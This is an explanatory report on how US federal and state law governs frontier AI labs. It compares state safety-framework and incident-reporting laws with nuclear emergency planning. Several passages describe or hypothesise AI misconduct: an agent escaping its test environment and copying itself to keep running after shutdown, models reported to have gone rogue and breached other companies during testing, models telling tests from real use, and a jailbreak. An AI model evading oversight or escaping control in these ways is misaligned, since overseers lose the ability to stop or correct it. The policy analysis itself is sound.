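# What the law lets frontier AI labs do, and whether anyone has a plan for a catastrophic AI failure

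## What is a frontier AI lab, and what would count as a catastrophic failure?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write prose and computer code, answer science questions and operate other software, whereas most earlier programs did only one job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the best-known labs. Several labs have acknowledged that their models might help someone build a weapon, and lawmakers in a number of countries and US states have started to write rules for the labs. Those rules deal mainly with preventing a disaster. Whether anyone has a plan if prevention fails depends on what counts as a failure and what counts as a plan.

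### Frontier models and their makers

Engineers train a frontier model rather than write it line by line. They set up a large network of simple processing units and feed it billions or trillions of examples. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model's weights. For most purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that the first phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

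Few companies can train a frontier model, and a statute can single them out by the amount of computation they use. US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. The training method also leaves developers unsure what their models can do. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be afterwards.

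*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, gave examples of frontier models from eight companies as of March 2025. Five were American (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and three were Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The models it listed are now old, and because "frontier" is a relative term, a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

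### Training, internal use and deployment

Law can apply to a model at three stages. A rule on training can prevent a model from being built or change how it is built, but at that stage no one yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

Internal use begins when the company's own staff start using the model, whether to test it, write software or help with research on its successor, and it counts even if the company never releases the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. Bengio and colleagues, who use the phrase "internal deployment", note that the public knows little about how companies build, test and safeguard their models, and even less about this stage. A law that takes effect only at release does not cover this period, when a capable model may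 already have access to the company's own computers.

Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. Usually the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers reach the model through an app or a programming interface, so the company can cut off access. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to download. A company cannot recall an "open-weight" model like this, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

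A lab can slow down at any of these points. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic announced a measure for each on November 30, 2026. The company postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks, introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers use a newly trained model to help develop future ones, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step and said no security or safety risk had prompted it.

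### Three kinds of catastrophic failure

US state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A failure on that scale could happen in quite different ways.

In misuse, a person intends harm and the model helps. The usual example is someone without laboratory training who uses a model's guidance to produce a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. It is hard to say how much this help would matter, because an attacker still needs materials and equipment, and researchers have trouble measuring how much those obstacles hold people back. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. Criminals and state-linked groups already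 use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a model that uses tools to pursue a goal with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside the direction of its developer or user and nobody can readily bring it back. It doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. For example, an agent working on a long research task might find a way out of its test environment, copy itself to servers elsewhere, and keep running after engineers switch off the original. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. That judgment is now dated, as by November 2026 Scripps News was reporting that models had gone rogue and breached other companies during testing. Such a breach is outside the developer's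 direction, but whether it counts as loss of control depends on how readily the developer could stop it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a spectrum, from minor deviations to human extinction.

An accident can also spread through connected systems without an attacker or a runaway agent. Suppose thousands of companies use one model to handle orders and payments, and an update causes it to reject valid invoices. Suppliers stop delivering, hospitals run short of drugs, and other automated purchasing systems worsen the shortage by over-ordering. Apollo Research recommends that anyone assessing where to use advanced AI look for such cascades across AI systems and ordinary ones. The evidence for this kind of catastrophe is indirect. Bengio and colleagues document smaller failures, in which models fabricate information or write faulty code, and add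 that agents leave people less chance to step in before harm occurs.

Real events may not fit neatly into one category. A runaway agent that breaks into a hospital's network has carried out a cyberattack that no person ordered, and a statute written for human attackers may fit it badly.

### What a law can require

Legal duties differ mostly in when they apply and in who has to prove what. Under licensing, an activity is forbidden until an authority approves it, and the company bears the burden of proof. For example, the maker of a new airliner must satisfy an aviation authority that the design is safe before it carries passengers. Under a licensing system for frontier models, a lab would need approval before it trained a model, used it internally or released it, depending on which stage the law covered.

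A company under a duty of care doesn't need permission, but it must take reasonable precautions. An aircraft maker that skipped an obvious test of the wings would breach this duty, and so might a lab that released a model without checking whether it helped people make weapons. Much depends on what counts as "reasonable", and AI has few settled standards. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that Colorado had enacted a duty of care for developers and deployers of AI systems that make decisions about people.

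A duty to publish is a weaker requirement. If it were the only rule in aviation, a manufacturer would have to publish a description of its safety testing, but the plane could fly whatever the description contained. The equivalent for a lab is a safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. A company can satisfy a publication rule with a weak document, unless the law also requires it to do what it has written. Still, Bommasani and colleagues found the industry so opaque in key areas that they recommended a "trust but verify" approach, centered on disclosure and outside checks on what companies disclose.

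Reporting duties begin after something has gone wrong. A lab that reports an escaped agent may alert other labs to the danger, just as an airline that reports a near miss may help prevent a later accident. Bommasani and colleagues favored a reporting system for AI partly because existing regulators could often act on the information without new powers. The weak point is the definition of a reportable event, since a company need not report what falls outside it.

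Liability comes last. People injured by the crash or the model sue for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. This works less well for the largest disasters, because victims must show what caused their losses and no company can pay out more than it has.

### Preventing a failure and planning for one

Most of these duties are meant to make a failure less likely, and none of them alone settles what happens in the first hour of one. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every substantial harm, and Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to miss some incidents. One reason is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice until after release. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that good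 choices can make the risks very small but never zero. The commentator thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that some risk will remain.

A contingency plan is for that remainder. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, gives the reason for having one in NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Emergency Preparedness and Response*: preparation simplifies decisions during the emergency itself. To do that, a plan has to settle five matters in advance:

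- the trigger, meaning the event or reading that sets the plan in motion;
- the decision-maker, a person or office with the authority to act;
- the action that follows;
- notification, meaning who must hear of it and how fast;
- rehearsal, so that the people involved have done it before.

The emergency plan for a US nuclear power plant settles all five of them, while a promise to "respond appropriately" to a serious incident settles none.

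Its trigger is a set of thresholds called "emergency action levels", which are based on measurements such as radiation or the pressure inside the containment structure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the plant's operator to agree on these levels with state and local authorities and to get the NRC's approval. Once the instruments show that the plant has passed one of the levels, staff have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare an emergency in one of four classes, the most serious of which is a "general emergency". They may not treat this time as a chance to fix the fault and avoid declaring an emergency.

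According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*, plant staff recommend protective measures, such as evacuating a town, and state or local officials decide whether to take them. The plant's emergency plan must identify those officials and describe the powers of whoever takes charge at the plant.

The usual minimum in a general emergency is to evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind. Others within about ten miles will most likely be advised to stay indoors. Potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from one kind of radioactive material, supplements both measures. Operators estimate in advance how long an evacuation would take, and must revise the estimate if the local population grows enough to slow it appreciably.

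The operator must also be able to alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring the emergency. When the danger is urgent, the warning system must be designed to reach the public in about 15 more minutes. At that pace, a warning should reach people nearby about 45 minutes after the first alarming reading. Residents receive basic instructions every year, and the main warning system must have a backup.

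The plant and the surrounding authorities rehearse the plan together every two years. The NRC inspects the exercise and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates it. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle and include an armed attack on the plant and an accident that escalates quickly. The operator has to correct any weaknesses found. If the exercise does not test the plan satisfactorily, the regulators can require another.

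The NRC enforces the plan through licensing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.47 Emergency plans*, it may not issue a first full-power operating license without finding "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. It can also shut down a running reactor that no longer meets the standard. The rule allows some flexibility. For instance, if a state or local government refuses to take part in planning, the operator may still get its license by showing that its own plan makes up for the gap. The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would keep the reasonable assurance test but loosen more of the detailed requirements. Power Magazine reported that these include some on exercises and public alerts.

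The regulation dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania exposed poor planning and communication among the authorities. According to the NRC, radiation from a commercial plant has never physically injured a member of the US public, so the evidence that these plans work comes largely from exercises.

A reactor is also easier to plan for than a frontier model. It stays in one place, its instruments measure well-understood quantities, and forecasters can estimate how fast a release will drift with the wind. A model can run in many data centers at once, and no instrument reliably shows that it has begun to act against instructions. If the company holds the only copy of the weights, the obvious emergency action is to shut the model down. Once the weights are public, or a thief or the model itself has copied them elsewhere, the plan needs some other action,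 and the people who must carry it out may not work for the company.

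## Does US federal law limit what a frontier lab may build or release?

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a company to get approval, run tests or notify the government before it trains, uses or releases a frontier model. The operator of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, needs federal approval before starting. The executive branch has mostly asked labs to cooperate, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a lab that turns down a request may still receive a binding order.

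### Training, internal use and release

The federal government once required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Joe Biden imposed this duty in 2023 through Executive Order 14110. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute whose Title VII lets the government collect information from industry. Companies didn't need permission to carry on.

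President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. The order that followed instructed agencies to put innovation first and reduce regulatory burdens, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). Trump's later orders have not restored the reporting duty, so a lab can now train a model of any size without telling a federal agency.

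No federal rule specifically covers internal use, so a lab can use a model internally for as long as it likes before releasing it. The export order of June 2026 restricted internal use at one lab, but only by employees who were foreign nationals.

The Trump administration has said that companies don't need its approval to release a model. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up voluntary testing and states that nothing in the testing section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. A month later, OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.6, whose release it had limited at the government's request. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8, a White House official denied that the government had approved the release, saying that a company doesn't need such permission.

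### The campaign against state AI laws

Some states have passed AI laws where Congress has not, and the administration has spent a year trying to stop them. Trump began on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to an accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the attorney general must form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary must publish an evaluation of state laws that conflict with national policy, and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them.

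These instructions bind federal officials, so labs still have to obey state law. A state that keeps its law risks a lawsuit and the loss of the grant. Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, usually rests on an act of Congress. Congress barred states from regulating airline prices and routes, for example, but it has passed nothing similar for AI. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) concludes that creating the task force does not by itself change what companies must do.

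Pam Bondi, then attorney general, launched the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that her memo gave three grounds for challenging state laws: they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override them, or they are otherwise illegal. The argument that federal regulations override state law looks weak against a state law on frontier models, because there is no federal statute on the same subject for it to conflict with.

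The Justice Department's best-known case concerned a different kind of law, a Colorado statute that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care. xAI sued Colorado over the statute in April 2026, and the department joined the suit. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) summarizes the department's argument that the statute violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On May 14 Colorado's governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices. The suit may have helped to weaken the law, but it set no precedent because no court had ruled by then.

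The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have fared better so far. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a review of the year's federal moves published on November 29, mentions no suit against any of them. It also reports that on July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. In March the White House had also asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which only Congress could enact, and bills are pending. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that state legislatures were regulating AI more and more six months after the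 December order.

### Voluntary testing before release

No statute requires a lab to submit its frontier models for federal testing or penalizes one that declines. The testing began as an arrangement between a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the Commerce Department formerly called the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The details later disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026).

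The June order was meant to make testing more regular. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in May, then canceled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 was nearly identical to the May draft, and both ruled out an FDA-style approval system.

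Under the order, agencies had 60 days to design the process. It works as follows:

- Officials measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, using a classified set of tests.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
- The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.

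The order requires federal agencies to run the tests and meet the deadlines. Developers may decline to take part, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Those that do take part do not have to delay a release, even if the results are alarming. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify as "covered" just because it could help a novice make a pathogen or tended to evade its developer's control.

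Officials finished the framework in August but kept it from the public. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both can be true, since companies can agree in private. Because the framework and any agreements are not public, outsiders can't check which models cross the threshold, who the trusted partners are, or what a participating lab has promised.

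In late September, Trump and six companies signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters, 2026) identifies the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 3 the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The planned controls include monitoring to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That would cover internal use, which the June order barely addresses, but a company that missed a deadline would not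 be breaking the law.

### From a request to an export order

When a voluntary request fails, the government may have another power to use. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it would need a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Scoop*, June 12, 2026).

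The restriction covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that complying required it to disable both models for every customer.

Another company had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Sacks said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that it had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between the accounts.

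Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed but said it did not prefer to release models this way. A competitor had just lost two products, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

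Commerce relaxed the Anthropic order on June 26 by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on both models around the end of the month. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

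#### Is access to a model an export?

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, without public consultation. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep items away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

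*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and calls the legal framework at least plausible. The case is strongest for the model's weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive those. They send prompts and get answers back, and lawyers disagree about whether that exchange counts as an export.

The Commerce Department's past statements suggest that it lacks the power to apply export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The law firm also found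 no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which names particular countries, to cover all foreigners.

The department has two possible replies. The first is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, counters that with ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover that version. The second reply, raised by Rozenshtein, is that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. The essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular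 answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls about a week later, which ended the immediate dispute but did not settle whether it had the power to impose them. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

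The letter worked as an emergency brake within hours, but only because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. A lab with reliable nationality checks could have kept serving American customers, and its American staff could have kept using the models internally. Rozenshtein warns that a ban on access by foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

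### Emergency powers over trade and production

Another possible source of authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to cut off some cloud services to Russia. The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers the act as a hypothetical alternative to the letter and finds it even weaker. An exemption called the Berman Amendment protects "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The act would also be of little use if the danger came from an American company's own use of its model. A Lawfare article on whether a president could make vetting compulsory briefly rejects this act and the Communications Act of 1934, leaving the Defense Production Act as the remaining option.

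That act does reach purely domestic business. Title I lets the president move a government order to the front of a company's queue, which is routine in defense buying. It also lets him make a company accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. On a broad reading, a president might use the allocation power to take computing capacity away from a dangerous training run. But the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites.

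In the one prominent dispute over using Title I on a model developer, the government was trying to obtain a model rather than stop one. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the act because Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. When Anthropic still refused, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also took measures against Anthropic, but a federal district court found them unlawful and temporarily blocked them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). The government can stop buying from a lab that refuses its demands, but the courts may limit how far it can go in punishing that lab.

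Lawyers disagree about whether Title I can force a company to supply something it doesn't already sell. Some federal agencies think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The department's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". It is also doubtful whether the act allows an order to stop work, because Congress wrote it to get things made.

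Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes administrations of both parties for widening the meaning of national defense to turn the act into a general tool of economic intervention. As of February, the act's most recent extension ran only through September 2026. Trump still invoked part of it in a memo on October 22, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The memo concerned financial incentives for energy projects, so it doesn't establish that the Title I powers remain available.

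If they do, a lab that defied an order would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects that Anthropic would have obeyed under protest and asked a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. A lab told to shut down a model could do the same, and a court might block the government's order during the emergency.

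## What do California, New York and Illinois require of frontier labs?

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it also had a section on third-party audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the tech industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, which drew on the report that Newsom had requested from Bommasani and colleagues. The final law contains neither the shutdown requirement nor the audits. A committee analysis for the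 California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

Only California's law is in force so far. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it takes effect in two stages, at the start of 2027 and the start of 2028.

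### The company writes the rules it must follow

All three laws center on a safety framework that the company itself writes. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the enacted text, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

A lab might write in its framework that it will not release a model with advanced biological capabilities until outside biologists have tested the safeguards. No official asked for that promise or has to approve it, but once it is in the framework, the lab has to keep it. If the lab releases the model without the test, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the lab also falsely claims that the biologists tested the safeguards, it commits a separate violation,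 because a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

The lab can also change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The justification doesn't have to satisfy anyone. On a plain reading, a lab that no longer wants to involve the biologists could drop the promise, release the model and publish its justification up to 30 days later.

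The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- the use of national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- measures to reduce the risks that those assessments find;
- review of the assessments and measures before the company releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
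- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updates to the framework itself;
- security for the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The statute requires a lab to describe each subject but sets no minimum content for any of them. For example, a lab has to define thresholds, but it can set them as high as it likes. It also has to describe its approach to using third parties for assessment, but the statute doesn't require it to hire one.

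The item on incidents is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a contingency plan. Of the five matters such a plan has to settle, SB 53 itself covers only notification, by setting deadlines for reporting to the authorities. A framework could leave out who may shut a model down, what would prompt them to do it, and whether they have ever practiced. A court might reject a one-sentence description, but the statute sets no standard for judging a longer one.

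The design also gives labs a reason to be vague. A lab that promises to cut off a runaway agent within an hour breaks the law if it takes three, and it would be much harder to show that a lab had broken a promise to take "appropriate steps". But publicity gives labs a reason to be specific, since researchers, journalists and customers can compare frameworks. New York's wording is slightly tougher than California's. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the two requirements as identical, though, and no court can test the difference until the New York law takes effect.

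The company must publish a second document, a transparency report, when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The company can publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders may have no time to read it before the model is in use. It may also redact anything that would expose trade secrets, weaken its cybersecurity, or endanger the public or national security. It must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed and why.

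### Confidential summaries of internal use

A model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. SB 53 requires a large developer to cover internal use in its framework and to send a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summary is due every three months unless the company notifies the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." New York and Illinois also allow other schedules, but only if the regulator agrees.

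Companies file the summaries through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers and the public can also use the portal to report critical safety incidents. The office's information about internal use is a company's summary of an assessment that the same company designed and carried out. SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test or set a level of danger at which the lab must stop or the state must step in. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit, but the statute doesn't require it to review the summaries. The statute also gives the office no power to order a lab to stop using a model.

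The public doesn't see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern has some merit, since a summary might explain how a model evaded its monitoring, and an attacker could use that.

But the exemption covers the whole document, including the harmless parts. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but the report doesn't have to mention the risks of internal use. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's regulator may share both incident reports and summaries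 with other government bodies. In California, a summary with alarming findings could reach a few people at one office who have no clear instructions on what to do next.

### How the three laws differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse most of the text of California's law. All three laws define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in nearly the same words. They differ mainly in how quickly labs must report and whether anyone outside a lab checks its claims.

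| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Same thresholds as California |
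| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general enforces |
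| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

California's 15-day period begins when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the statute doesn't define "discovers." Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises in-house lawyers to choose their own definition. A lab could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the period begins once the lab knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

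Even the 24-hour deadline is long compared with the 15 minutes a nuclear operator has to alert the authorities after declaring an emergency. A report within 24 hours could still help officials contain a slow leak or warn other labs, but it is little use against an agent that spreads within an hour. The urgent report also goes to an "appropriate" authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. Unless the company has chosen one beforehand, someone at the lab has to work out whom to call.

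The fines are small for companies of this size. For a lab just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, although fines for several violations could add up. New York's original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their statutes. California's statute doesn't expressly bar them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties.

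#### Registration in New York and Illinois

From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contact people. The requirement resembles licensing, but neither statute makes a model's safety a condition of filing. A lab that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes.

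Each company must name a main contact and two substitutes to receive government inquiries, and this list might be useful in an emergency. The statutes don't require any of the three to have authority over a model or to be reachable at night.

New York's office may also write rules, and it can consider extra requirements on what labs disclose after an incident and on sharing their plans and protocols. It could therefore ask for something closer to a contingency plan without new legislation. SB 53 gives Cal OES a much narrower rulemaking power, which lets it accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of California's. That power has little use at present because there is no federal incident-reporting law for frontier models.

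#### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed with support from both parties, by 52 votes to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must report incidents and publish transparency reports from 2027, but they don't need to have a framework until 2028. The delay should matter little for labs that California's law already covers.

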